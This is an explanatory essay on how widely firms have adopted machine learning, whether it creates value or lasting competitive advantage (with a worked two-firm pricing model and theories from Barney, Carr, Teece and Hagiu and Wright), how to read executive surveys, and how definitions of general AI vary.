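# Machine learning in firms: how widely it has been adopted, whether it gives a competitive advantage, and what that says about general AI

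## What counts as adopting machine learning, creating value and gaining an advantage

Machine learning (ML) is software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes. By 2017 lenders used it to score borrowers, payment companies to catch fraud, retailers to manage stock and recommend products, and advertisers to choose which adverts to show each person. Most business surveys count it under the wider label "artificial intelligence" (AI).

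*Reshaping Business With Artificial Intelligence* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey of more than 3,000 executives, managers and analysts that *MIT Sloan Management Review*, a management magazine, and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran in the spring of 2017. Almost 85% of respondents expected AI to bring their companies a competitive advantage or sustain one, but only about one company in five had built AI into any product or process.

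People who forecast general AI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, took an interest in how businesses used machine learning because slow or unprofitable uptake might be a sign that general AI was still far off. But the survey's contrast is easy to misread because it compares a forecast about competitive advantage with a count of users, and neither figure measures whether the technology benefited its users.

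### How firms used machine learning around 2018

Most of the period's successes came from supervised learning, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer collects past cases with the correct answer for each. The software uses these to work out how to map the inputs, usually written X, to the answer, Y, and then estimates Y for new cases. In fraud detection, X is the details of a shop transaction and Y is whether it was fraudulent. In customer retention, X is what people have bought and Y is what they will buy next. The method suits jobs where people recognise the right answer but cannot write down how they reached it.

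Predictive ML covers uses in which software estimates an unknown quantity, such as next week's demand or the chance that a borrower will default. An estimate only has an effect if the firm acts on it. For example, a lender sets the score below which it refuses a loan, a retailer orders stock based on the forecast, and a website ranks adverts partly by the estimated chance of a click.

Udacity, an online education company, used machine learning to improve how its salespeople answered enquiries in a chat room. Its cofounder Sebastian Thrun had noticed that some of them did much better than others. Thrun and a graduate student, Zayd Enam, realised that the chat logs were already a set of labelled examples, because each conversation either ended in a sale or didn't. Enam used the logs to predict how the successful salespeople would answer the most common questions, and passed those predictions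 to their colleagues as suggestions, though the colleagues still ran the conversations. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the sales staff became 54% more effective and could serve twice as many customers at a time. These figures compare a single team before and after the change, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from other changes in the same months.

Udacity was lucky to have the records it needed. Jacob Spoelstra, a director of data science at Microsoft, told Ransbotham and colleagues about clients who wanted software to predict equipment breakdowns but had recorded too few, or none, for the software to learn from.

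### What generative AI changed

Generative AI is ML that produces text, images or code, usually in response to a request in ordinary language. The methods are older, but few firms used them before 2022, and most commercial products date from that year or later. In 2021, 1% of EU enterprises used software that generated written or spoken language, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among large enterprises the figure was 5%, the lowest for any type of AI, compared with 13% for ML that analyses data and 15% for software that automates workflows or helps with decisions.

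*Artificial intelligence in Europe*, on the EU's open-data portal, data.europa.eu, reports that by 2025, 9% of companies used AI to generate text, speech or code, and 10% used it to generate images, video or audio. Another use, text mining, which analyses existing documents, was at 12%. The categories do not exactly match those of 2021, but the rise from 1% to 9% in generating text, speech or code is too large for relabelling to explain.

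Generative tools came after predictive ones and did not replace them. *Embracing the digital transition* (Bencivelli, Formai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of Italian firms with at least 20 employees used AI in a Bank of Italy survey from early 2024, and only 5% used generative AI. Most of the AI users had only predictive tools. A year later, 27% of firms used one or both kinds, according to *The Bank of Italy survey* in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Firms also tend to use the two kinds in different departments. Italy's statistical office found generative AI mostly in marketing and administration, and predictive ML in IT security, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Istat survey*.

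The requirements for adopting machine learning have also changed. In 2017, a company that wanted a fraud model generally needed its own history of fraud to train it on, whereas a company that wants help drafting letters can now subscribe to a finished product. A firm that says "We use AI" in 2026 therefore means something different from a firm that said it in 2018, and has often made a smaller commitment.

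### Use, value and advantage

People often conflate three claims about machine learning in a firm that each need separate evidence: that the firm uses the technology, that using it creates value, and that it gives the firm an advantage over its rivals.

Adoption is the easiest of the three to establish. A bank that uses an ML model to check every card payment has adopted ML. The adoption rate is the share of firms that say they use the technology, and it means little unless the survey question and the period are given. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites an American example in which 7% of firms say yes when a survey asks whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and 17% say yes when it asks about use in any business function.

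Whether a survey counts firms or workers matters about as much. Employment-weighted adoption is the share of workers whose employer uses the technology, so a large firm weighs more than a small one. Bencivelli and colleagues estimate that this share was 29% in Italy in 2024, compared with 13% of firms. The worker share is higher because large firms adopt more often, and it includes workers who never use the technology themselves. Adoption rates also don't measure how much a firm uses the technology. Around 40% of the Italian adopters were only experimenting, and 13% of adopters, or less than 2% of all firms, used AI extensively.

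Value created is the total gain from using a technology, whether it goes to the firm, its customers, its workers or its suppliers. Value captured is the part that one party keeps, usually the adopting firm in this literature. Suppose a grocer's demand forecasts save €1 million a year in spoiled food, and competition then forces the grocer to make price cuts that save shoppers €700,000 a year. The forecasts create €1 million of value a year, of which the grocer captures €300,000 and the shoppers capture the rest.

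To show that using machine learning creates value, a study has to compare adopters' results with what they would have been without it. Ropele and Tagliabracci attempt this for Italian firms with at least 50 employees in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*. They use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in adopters' results and subtracts the change in non-adopters' results over the same period. This method is sound if both groups' results would have changed by the same amount without adoption. They found that adopters' profitability and value added per employee rose while unit labour costs stayed broadly stable, so the gain did not come from holding down wages. Adopters also expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did, which hints that customers may receive part of the gain.

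Simply comparing users with non-users can credit the technology with success that adopters already had, an error known as selection. Bencivelli and colleagues found that AI was more common in firms that had more structured management and high spending on research and development well before 2024, and such firms would probably have done well without AI.

Using machine learning does not guarantee value. Among the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that firms at an early stage of adoption were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while firms that had embedded AI deeply were about 6% more profitable. Adoption had no significant link to revenue per employee. The costs may come before the returns, or more profitable companies may be able to afford deeper adoption, so selection is a concern in this study too. Research on euro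 area firms, described by Cyprus Mail in *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), also found no significant overall difference in productivity between users and non-users. These results do not prove that AI created no value. If a firm passes its savings on in lower prices, its customers gain, but its revenue per employee may not change.

A firm has a competitive advantage if it outperforms its rivals and continues to do so after they have had time to respond. Evidence of this would be an adopter's profit margin pulling ahead of its competitors' after it installs a system, and staying ahead some years later, when those competitors have bought or built their own. Few datasets contain such evidence. The Italian gains are relative to firms that had not yet adopted, so it is unclear how much will remain once those firms catch up. The same uncertainty applies to Udacity's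 54%, since any rival with a sales chat room could mine its own logs.

Machine learning can therefore create value for a firm without giving it an advantage, most clearly when every competitor can buy the same tool. Castellacci gives the example of a retailer that subscribes to a standard recommendation service. The service is new to the retailer but common in its market, and firms in that position buy it to avoid falling behind.

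He also describes a case that suggests the opposite. In 2025 the professional services firm KPMG applied an AI assistant from the software company SAP to KPMG's own archive of about 200,000 pages on past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. An advantage is plausible because KPMG's competitors can buy the assistant but not the archive. However, fewer errors and saved time are evidence only about KPMG's own costs. Showing an advantage would also require evidence that KPMG won work from those competitors or earned more on its work.

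A firm can gain an advantage while creating very little value. If better advert targeting brings a shop customers who would otherwise have bought much the same goods next door, the shop's profits rise and the neighbour's fall by a similar amount. The adopting firm's profits are therefore a poor measure of what the technology adds to the whole economy.

### What the 2017 figures measured

These distinctions make the survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG seem less paradoxical. In it, 84% of respondents agreed, either strongly or somewhat, that AI would allow their organisation "to obtain or sustain a competitive advantage". Because the statement included sustaining an advantage, a market leader who only hoped to stay in front could agree with it.

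Five percent of respondents said their organisation had incorporated AI extensively in its processes and offerings, and 18% said it had done so in some of them. Together these make 23%, the "one in five". Another 23% had pilot projects, and the other 54% had adopted nothing, though more than half of that group planned to. Ransbotham and colleagues used a dictionary definition of AI, which covers any computer system that can do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. This is broader than ML, so a respondent whose company ran an old rule-based system could fairly have said yes. The sample came partly from the magazine's readers and "other interested parties", who were probably keener on the subject than the average manager. The true adoption rate across all firms was very likely lower.

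A company can expect an advantage from AI it has not yet installed without contradicting itself, but companies that sell to the same customers cannot all gain an advantage over one another. In the same survey, 69% of respondents expected their current competitors to use AI, and 75% expected new competitors to enter their market with it. Many of these respondents may have been right that AI would be useful to them but wrong that it would give them an advantage over competitors.

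### What "general AI" means

None of the business software of 2017 was close to general AI. Brynjolfsson and McAfee stressed how narrow it was, giving the example of a system that translated Chinese speech into English but could not be expected to recommend a restaurant in Beijing.

Definitions of general AI vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects the main ones. OpenAI's charter defines general AI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Other definitions require the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, or the ability to automate nearly all AI research. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution.

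AI may already have met some of these standards, but it has yet to meet others. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that some commercial models have reached a kind of general AI. Her reason was that Anthropic's model writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. On a test based on the well-educated-adult definition, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with long-term memory among the critical gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 2023 claim that a new model showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The two sides largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about what to call it.

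Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it spreads into widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity and jobs. On their account, a researcher who expects general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

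## Theory: why a useful technology may give its users no lasting advantage

Most executives in the 2017 survey expected AI to give their company an advantage, and most also expected their competitors to use it. In a standard economic model, a technology can work as promised, spread to every firm in a market and leave all of them earning less than before. Other theories describe when one firm can keep the gain.

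### Two firms and one cost-saving tool

The economist Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers at opposite ends of a street, with buyers spread evenly between them. Each buyer's total cost is the seller's price plus the cost of travelling to the shop. The street can also represent taste, with one product at each end and most buyers wanting something in between. The preference parameter, t, is the cost of travelling the whole street. When t is high, buyers switch sellers only if the difference in price is large.

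Suppose that 1 million buyers each buy one unit a year, that t is €3, and that two firms, A and B, have the same unit cost. A's share of the buyers is 1/2 + (B's price − A's price)/(2t), so a price €0.60 below B's would give A 60% of the market. Each firm sets the price that earns it the most, given the other's price. With equal costs, both charge their unit cost plus t. Each makes a profit of €3 a unit on 500,000 sales, or €1.5 million a year.

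Now a vendor offers an ML tool that cuts unit cost by €0.90, for a fee of €200,000 a year. If only A buys it, A lowers its price by €0.60 and B has to lower its own by €0.30. A then makes €3.30 on each sale and serves 55% of the buyers, earning €1.815 million before the fee. B makes €2.70 on each sale to the other 45%, earning €1.215 million.

In general, a firm whose unit cost is d below its rival's has a margin of t + d/3 and serves a share (t + d/3)/(2t) of the buyers. Multiplying the two gives its profit per buyer in the market:

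(t + d/3)²/(2t)

The value of d is 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B. If both firms buy the tool, their costs are equal again, so d is zero and each earns €1.5 million before the fee, as it did at the start. The table shows profits after the fee, in millions of euros a year.

| | B does not buy | B buys |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not buy** | A 1.500, B 1.500 | A 1.215, B 1.615 |
| **A buys** | A 1.615, B 1.215 | A 1.300, B 1.300 |

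A does better by buying the tool whatever B does. Buying raises A's profit from €1.5 million to €1.615 million if B doesn't buy, and from €1.215 million to €1.3 million if B does. B faces the same choice, so both buy, and each ends up €200,000 a year worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Prices have fallen by the full €0.90, so customers gain €900,000 a year, while the firms capture none of the value the tool creates.

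A manager at A could still truthfully report that the tool pays for itself, because giving it up while B kept it would cost A €85,000 a year.

### What would change the result

B may need time to respond. A earns an extra €115,000 after the fee for each year that it alone has the tool, and it keeps that money even if B catches up.

Prices fall in the example because the tool lowers the cost of each extra sale. If it saved each firm €450,000 a year in fixed overheads, neither would have a reason to change its price, and each would keep €250,000 after the fee, at least until the higher profits attracted a third seller. The example also assumes a fixed number of sales. If lower prices brought in new buyers, the firms could earn back some or all of the fee.

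Some tools change t itself. Software that tailors each firm's product more closely to its own customers could raise t by making them less willing to switch. If t rose from €3 to €3.60 and costs stayed the same, each firm would earn €1.6 million after the fee, and buyers would pay €0.60 more. A price-comparison service would have the opposite effect.

The assumption that matters most for machine learning is that the tool works equally well in both firms. Suppose B has kept poor records, so the tool saves it only €0.30 a unit. Once A has the tool, buying it would raise B's profit by about €92,000, which is less than the fee. B therefore does not buy it, and A keeps earning €1.615 million as long as B's records stay poor. A's advantage comes from its better records, since B could buy the same tool.

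### Resources that rivals cannot copy

The management scholar Jay Barney offered a general test for lasting advantage in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991). A resource must be valuable, meaning that it lets a firm cut its costs or offer something buyers will pay more for. It must also be rare among competitors, hard for them to imitate, and without a good substitute. This approach is known as the resource-based view of the firm. Good records might meet all four conditions. The tool in the example is valuable, but it fails the other three because the vendor will sell it to anyone.

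Barney had also argued that a firm can pay so much for a resource that owning it brings no gain. In the example, both firms would buy the tool at any fee below €285,000. A vendor that knew this could charge almost that much and leave each firm with little more than €1.215 million. A firm profits from buying a resource only if it pays less than the resource is worth to it, either because it knew more than the seller or because it was lucky.

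Critics object that the resource-based view is circular because it defines a valuable resource as one that improves performance. The objection is fair when a researcher looks at a successful company and concludes that whatever it owns must be valuable and rare. It is weaker when the researcher names the resource in advance, such as ten years of repair records, and then checks whether firms that have it stay ahead.

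In *Information technology and sustained competitive advantage*, Mata, Fuerst and Barney (1995) applied the test to four features of information technology (IT): the capital it requires, proprietary technology, technical skills and managerial skills. They concluded that only managerial skill in using IT was likely to sustain an advantage, because competitors could acquire the other three.

### Carr's argument and the replies to it

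Nicholas Carr's *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003) made a similar case to a much wider audience. Carr distinguished proprietary technologies, such as a patented drug, which one company can own, from infrastructural technologies, such as railways, which are worth far more when many companies share them. An infrastructural technology can still give some firms an advantage early on, while access is scarce or few people understand how to use it. Around 1900 the largest American maker of nuts and bolts had its factory near Niagara Falls, close to one of the first big hydroelectric plants. Other manufacturers got ahead by fitting electric motors to individual machines, while their competitors used electricity to drive the old pulleys and gears. Both advantages faded once the grid spread and every new factory had power outlets throughout.

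Carr's main example from computing is American Hospital Supply, a distributor that introduced an electronic ordering system for hospitals in 1976. For several years no other distributor had one. From 1978 to 1983 the company's sales grew by 13% a year and its profits by 18%, well above the industry average. Then personal computers, packaged software and common networking standards arrived, and hospitals lost interest in a closed system. By the early 1990s the company's successor saw the system as a burden.

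He advised companies to spend less on IT, to let others buy first and to worry more about breakdowns than about opportunities. In support, he cited a comparison of 7,500 large American companies by the consulting firm Alinean. The 25 with the highest economic returns spent 0.8% of their revenue on IT, while a typical company spent 3.7%. This is weak evidence, because higher sales for any reason reduce IT spending as a share of revenue, and the figures do not cover what the companies did with their equipment.

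In one of the replies the magazine published, John Seely Brown and John Hagel agreed that IT alone rarely sets a company apart, but argued that the insight needed to change business practices around it is scarce. They cited a McKinsey study of the American economy between 1995 and 2000, which found a significant link between IT investment and productivity in only six of 59 industries. In each of the six, at least one company had changed how it worked and forced its competitors to follow. Walmart, the classic case, moved on to its next innovation while other retailers copied the last one, and kept a productivity lead of about 40%.

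They also rejected the comparison with railways and electricity, which settled into a standard form fairly quickly. Computing kept improving, which created new opportunities. Warren McFarlan and Richard Nolan of Harvard Business School pointed out that trains became about six times faster over 80 years, while a computer made in 2000 ran 10 million times faster than one from the 1960s.

Carr answered many of his critics on his website. When the magazine *Computerworld* wrote that companies gain an advantage from processes, skills and execution, he replied that he could accept that. When the head of a software company boasted that several of America's largest firms were using its product to set themselves apart, Carr asked how distinctive the product could be if several of them had bought it.

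The two sides were closer than the article's title suggests. Neither believed that a firm could buy a lasting advantage from a vendor that also supplies its competitors. They disagreed about whether a skilled user could stay ahead by gaining one short-lived advantage after another.

Parts of machine learning soon became the kind of commodity that Carr described. Varian (*Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, 2018) reported that all the major cloud computing companies charged about a tenth of a cent to recognise what was in an image. Universities and technology companies were giving away algorithms and training data. The main bottleneck was a shortage of people who knew how to use them, and he thought universities were quickly catching up with demand.

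### Complementary assets and co-invention

David Teece developed the idea of complementary assets in 1986 to explain why inventors often earn less from an invention than other companies do. The book chapter *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* describes the three parts of his framework. The appropriability regime is how well the law and the nature of the technology protect an innovator's profits from imitators. The dominant design is the standard form a product eventually takes. Complementary assets are whatever else a firm needs to make money from the technology.

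Patents often protect inventions less well in practice than in theory. Teece argued that when an invention is easy to imitate, much of the profit goes to whoever holds the complementary assets that are hard to obtain. A sales force that has spent years learning to sell one kind of medical equipment is such an asset, while office space is not, because every competitor can rent it on similar terms. Teece was writing about inventors, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that buys machine learning. Its competitors can buy the software too, so any lasting advantage has to come from what a firm combines with it.

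The assets a firm needs depend on the type of AI, according to Castellacci. Predictive ML that works on structured data needs reliable data systems and people who can prepare the data and interpret the results, but it usually fits into decisions the firm already makes. Software that interprets images or sound needs cameras, sensors and engineers to install them. Generative AI is the easiest to start using, but it needs the most management because it changes how people work. A competitor can subscribe to the same writing assistant in a day but may need years to match a reorganised department. Firms also tend to invest in reorganising before they see the benefits, which is the idea behind the productivity J-curve.

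Co-invention occurs when a firm develops a new use for technology it has bought. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein introduced the term in 1996 in research on business computing. They found that co-invention cost more as an application became more complex and more specific to one firm. Vendors could do little to reduce that cost, because the work depended on knowledge of the customer's processes and data.

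Castellacci's first example of how hard such cases are to classify is KPMG's use of the SAP assistant, which halved coding errors in its software migration work. KPMG's contribution was to work out which of about three million documents were worth giving to the assistant. It did not train a model or devise a new method.

Competitors can buy the assistant but not KPMG's archive. The archive seems valuable, and no one else has a copy, but it may still fail Barney's test because rivals may have substitutes. Other large consulting firms also carry out software migrations and presumably keep records of them. If those records work about as well, the large firms would gain an advantage over small ones that have no archive, but KPMG would gain none over its main rivals, and competition could lead them to pass the savings on to clients.

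Any advantage from co-invention also lasts only until competitors imitate the new use. There is little systematic evidence on how long that takes. Castellacci reviewed 44 studies of AI in firms and found none that examined co-invention. Existing surveys do not record whether a use of AI is new to the firm's market or only to the firm.

### The data feedback loop

An archive like KPMG's is a fixed stock of data unless the firm keeps adding to it. A data feedback loop would give a leader an advantage that becomes harder to match over time, because more users yield more data, and the data improves the product, which attracts more users. Google Maps is a common example, since its traffic predictions improve as more drivers use it.

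In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), Hagiu and Wright worked out when such a loop protects a leader. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant compete for the same buyers in every period, and whichever offers better value for money gets all of them. Each buyer values a firm's product at s + f(N), where s is the product's value without any learning, and f(N) is the value added by learning over the N periods in which the firm has made sales. Either firm may sell below cost now to collect data that will improve its product later.

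Having more data today is not enough to win. What counts is the average value of a firm's learning over the whole future, assuming that it wins every period from now on. Later periods count for less. If a euro next period is worth δ euros now, with δ below 1, this average is:

L = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N+1) + δ²f(N+2) + …]

The entrant wins if its s + L is at least as large as the incumbent's.

Suppose the two products are equally good apart from learning. The incumbent has learned all it can, which adds €5 to what its product is worth to each buyer. The entrant has no data, but its better algorithm adds €2 with each period of sales, up to €8. If δ is 0.9, L is €5 for the incumbent and about €6.19 for the entrant, so the entrant takes the market. It has to undercut the incumbent by €5 in the first period, €3 in the second and €1 in the third, after which it has the better product. If δ is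 0.7, the entrant's L is about €3.55, and the incumbent keeps the market.

If two firms have the same algorithm and equally good products, the one with more data wins, and its advantage grows until it has nothing left to learn. The model assumes that everyone knows how fast each firm will learn and that the entrant can cover its early losses. In practice, investors have to guess how fast each firm will learn and may refuse to fund the entrant's losses, so incumbents are probably safer than they are in the model.

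In the two-firm example, both firms could buy the same tool, so competition passed the whole saving to buyers. Here, the loser cannot buy the winner's data, so the winner keeps the benefit of what it learns. Buyers can even end up worse off as the winner pulls ahead, because the loser has less reason to offer them low prices. Hagiu and Wright accept that buyers might get some of the benefit in a more general model.

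In practice the loop protects a leader only under fairly demanding conditions, which Hagiu and Wright's *Is knowledge power?* illustrates with real products. The data has to improve something buyers care about. People choose a television mainly for its picture and size, so a manufacturer gains little from knowing what they watch, whereas recommendations are arguably the main reason for TikTok's success. The improvement also has to continue as data accumulates. A smart thermostat learns a household's habits quickly, and Nest, which made the first one, now has strong competitors. What a thermostat learns about one household is also of little use to the next, so the learning discourages existing customers from leaving but does not help the company win new ones.

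Competitors must also have no other way to get the data or the improvements that come from it. VAAK, a Tokyo start-up, used 100,000 hours of shop video to train software to spot shoplifters, but other start-ups can obtain similar footage. If user data leads a software company to a better design, its rivals can copy the design without the data. A call centre's method of matching callers with staff would be much harder to copy, because rivals cannot see it.

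A firm can also have a lot of data of the wrong kind. The founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email, said Google had no useful data for this task despite running Gmail and Google Calendar, because none of that data showed people negotiating with a software agent. Hagiu and Wright concluded in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that in most cases people greatly overestimate the advantage data gives.

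Varian argued that returns to data diminish, as they do for other inputs. In a test of software that identifies dog breeds, accuracy rose with the number of training images, but by less and less. In ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, error rates fell for several years while the amount of training data stayed the same, so the progress came from better algorithms, hardware and expertise. He also objected to the phrase "data network effects", because a company can hold huge amounts of data and gain nothing from it unless skilled people put it to use. He considered learning from data to be ordinary learning by doing, like that of a factory whose costs fall as it gains experience. Varian worked for Google, which had an interest in showing that large stocks of data do not shut out competitors.

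Gains in accuracy can remain valuable even as they get smaller. Hagiu and Wright give the example of software that helps drivers avoid collisions. It may need only a moderate amount of driving data to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%, but the last few points are worth a great deal because errors can kill. Rare cases also matter in web search, where people type many unusual queries. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from a network effect, because it learns both from its users as a whole and from each user's history.

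In *How to Win with Machine Learning* (2020), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue for moving early. An early entrant needs only enough training data to make predictions that customers will accept. Once customers use the product, the firm can see which predictions were right and use those results to improve the product. A later entrant must compete with the improved version from the start, unless it finds another source of data or customers whom the leader serves badly. This argument fits Hagiu and Wright's model if firms learn at similar rates, but a new method that learns much faster would weaken the early entrant's position.

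### What evidence could refute each theory

The theories lead to different expectations about what happens after competitors have had time to respond.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-firm model | When all competitors use the same cost-saving tool, prices fall and buyers get most of the gain | Adopters' margins stay higher for years after the whole market has adopted |
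| Resource-based view (Barney) | Only firms with something rare and hard to copy or replace stay ahead | Firms with ordinary data and skills stay ahead of rivals that use the same tool |
| IT as infrastructure (Carr) | Early adopters lose their lead as the technology becomes cheap and standard | Their lead holds or grows after the price has fallen |
| Complementary assets and co-invention | The same tool brings larger gains to firms with suitable data, skills and processes | Gains are about the same with or without them |
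| Data feedback loop | Where extra data keeps adding value and rivals learn no faster, the leader's product pulls further ahead | Entrants with much less data and no better algorithm catch up |

Testing the two-firm model requires data on prices and costs as well as profits. In the example, each firm earns €1.3 million a year after both buy a tool that cuts unit costs by €0.90. Each would earn the same if both paid the same fee for a tool that did nothing. Profit data alone could not distinguish the two cases, although buyers would be €900,000 a year better off with the tool that cuts costs.

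## Surveys of executives and practitioners

Firms rarely publish detailed prices and costs, so much of the early evidence on machine learning came from asking managers. Their answers look contradictory. The consulting firm Deloitte surveyed executives in 2018, and 82% reported a financial return on AI. In the 2019 round of a survey series that MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG began in 2017, seven in ten companies reported little or no effect.

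### How many respondents' firms used machine learning

McKinsey's *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018) reports on an online survey of 2,135 people in many countries, industries and kinds of job, which the consulting firm ran in February 2018. Of these, 47% said their company had embedded at least one of nine "AI capabilities" in its standard business processes, and another 30% said their company was piloting one. Only 21% said their company had embedded AI in several parts of the business.

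The nine capabilities included machine learning, computer vision, several kinds of language software, physical robots, self-driving vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats routine office tasks such as copying figures from one form into another. This software usually follows rules that a person has written, so a company could count as an AI user without using any machine learning. McKinsey conceded in a footnote that some people would not call it AI, but argued that such systems increasingly had AI built in. For machine learning alone, McKinsey gave the rate only as "at least 20 percent". It also reported rates of 39% at the most digitised companies and 16% at the rest, which imply an overall figure very close to 20%, less than half the headline rate.

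The analyst firm 451 Research arrived at a similar number. Its brief *Overcoming obstacles to machine learning adoption* (2019), hosted on an AI vendor's website, reports that 20% of enterprises had deployed machine learning by the second half of 2018 and another 33% planned to within a year.

O'Reilly Media, which publishes technical books and runs technology conferences, got a much higher figure from a much larger sample. BigDATAwire's *It's Still Early Days for Machine Learning Adoption* (2018) describes the survey, which more than 11,400 people answered in June 2018. Of these, 49% were still exploring ML and had no models in production (everyday use), 36% were "early adopters" with models in production for two to five years, and 15% were "sophisticated" users with more than five years' experience. These categories don't cover companies that had used models in production for less than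 two years.

About half of O'Reilly's respondents worked for organisations with ML in production, compared with a fifth of McKinsey's. The most likely reason is that O'Reilly sent its survey to people who had attended its data and AI conferences or used its material on related topics. Lorica and Nathan (2018) acknowledge in *5 findings from O'Reilly's machine learning adoption survey companies should know* that O'Reilly set out to "survey our audience". With 11,400 answers, the random error is only about one percentage point, but collecting more answers from the same audience would not remove the bias. O'Reilly also counted people, several of whom may have worked for the same company.

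The O'Reilly survey is more useful as a description of how experienced teams worked. According to Lorica and Nathan, 51% of respondents relied on their company's own data scientists to build models, and very few used cloud companies' automated model-building services. Deloitte surveyed executives rather than the model builders O'Reilly reached, and almost 60% of those executives obtained AI through business software that already contained it, more than by any other route.

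### Returns, and why the answers conflict

Deloitte surveyed 1,100 US executives in the third quarter of 2018. All worked for companies that were already testing or using AI, and all had to know about that use. Nine in ten were directly involved in their company's AI strategy, spending or projects. Of the respondents, 82% reported a financial return, and the median return on investment was 17%. Deloitte advised caution because fewer than half the companies tracked the figures needed to calculate a return accurately, such as project costs, savings and revenue. Many of the returns must therefore have been estimates by people responsible for the spending.

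In McKinsey's 2018 survey, 41% of users reported significant value from AI in the functions where they had deployed it, 37% reported moderate value, and 1% reported no value or a loss. In McKinsey's 2019 *Global AI Survey*, 63% of users reported higher revenue and 44% reported lower costs in the business units that used AI.

*Winning With AI* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2019), an MIT and BCG survey of 2,555 people in 97 countries, gave much gloomier results. Seven in ten companies reported minimal or no impact from AI so far. Nine in ten had invested in AI to some extent, but fewer than two in five of those reported any business gain from it in the previous three years. Among companies that had invested heavily, three in five reported a gain.

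McKinsey's "41% significant value" and this "seven in ten" differ mainly because they have different denominators. McKinsey asked about value only among respondents whose companies had piloted or embedded AI, who were 77% of its sample. If 41% of them saw significant value, they were about 32% of all respondents. The other 68%, close to seven in ten, saw less value or had no AI to judge.

Ransbotham and colleagues included non-users in their survey. Of the organisations sampled, 32% had not adopted AI and another 30% had only piloted it. Companies in either group were unlikely to cut costs or raise revenue with AI. The survey used the name Pioneers for the 20% of organisations that had adopted AI and understood it well. Among these, 70% had seen some business value, compared with only 20% of the less mature organisations. The AI users in McKinsey's survey were probably more like the Pioneers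 than like this sample as a whole.

The two surveys also asked about different levels of the firm. Suppose an insurer spends €1 billion a year, including €40 million on handling claims, and new software cuts the claims cost by 15%. The head of claims could fairly call the €6 million saving significant, while the finance director could fairly call it minimal because it is only 0.6% of total costs.

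A later McKinsey survey shows this effect within one sample. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked about both whole organisations and single functions. About 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a standard measure of profit. Many of the others reported gains in particular functions. In supply chain management, for example, 41% of those using AI said it had reduced costs, mostly by 10% or less.

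The results also depend on how a survey's questions are worded. In McKinsey's 2018 survey, "value" could include better decisions or faster service, and each respondent decided what counted as significant. MIT and BCG counted only lower costs or higher revenue, and in 2020 they made their definition stricter. BCG's *A Mere 10% of Organizations Achieve Significant Financial Benefits With AI* (2020) reports the result of that year's survey of more than 3,000 managers. According to Fortune's *Why do so few businesses see financial gains from using A.I* (2020), a company with annual revenue above $10 billion needed at least $100 million in extra revenue or savings for its benefits to count as significant, and smaller companies needed less. A company with $12 billion in revenue that gained $80 million from AI would therefore have been counted among the 90% without significant benefits.

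The 10% is again a share of all organisations, of which only 57% were piloting or deploying AI. If every success came from that group, about 18% of its members succeeded. Large measurable gains were therefore uncommon in 2020 even among companies that had started using AI, which is harder to explain away than the 2019 result.

### Firms' opinions of their own advantage

The survey result most relevant to competitive advantage comes from 451 Research, which in 2018 questioned about 550 IT decision-makers at organisations of all sizes. APMdigest's *Machine Learning* (2018) reports that 49% named competitive advantage as the most significant benefit they had "received" from machine learning. Better customer experience came next at 44%, and about a quarter named lower costs.

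Further down, the same article describes this figure as covering benefits that respondents "realized or expect to realize". Only about a fifth of enterprises had deployed ML at the time, so many of the answers were probably expectations. The three percentages also add up to well over 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one "most significant" benefit. SiliconANGLE's *Report shows how machine learning delivers big business benefits* (2018) omitted these details and reported that 49% of respondents had increased their competitive advantage thanks to the technology.

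Even a perfectly worded question would have been hard for managers to answer reliably, because they can see what their own company's software does but usually know little about how much competitors benefit from theirs. A good return doesn't show that a firm has an advantage. In the two-firm example, the tool paid for itself in both firms and put neither ahead.

Deloitte asked executives more directly about their rivals. Sixty-three percent said their company needed its AI projects to catch up with competitors or, at best, to open a narrow lead. This is roughly what the two-firm model would predict for a tool that everyone can buy. The respondents were enthusiasts, who were likely to overstate the advantage from AI, so this result deserves more weight than the 49%.

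Respondents have continued to report an advantage as use has spread. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, nearly half said AI had improved their organisation's competitive differentiation, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. Almost nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that used AI. Some of these organisations may well have gained an advantage over competitors that used it badly, but McKinsey did not ask those competitors.

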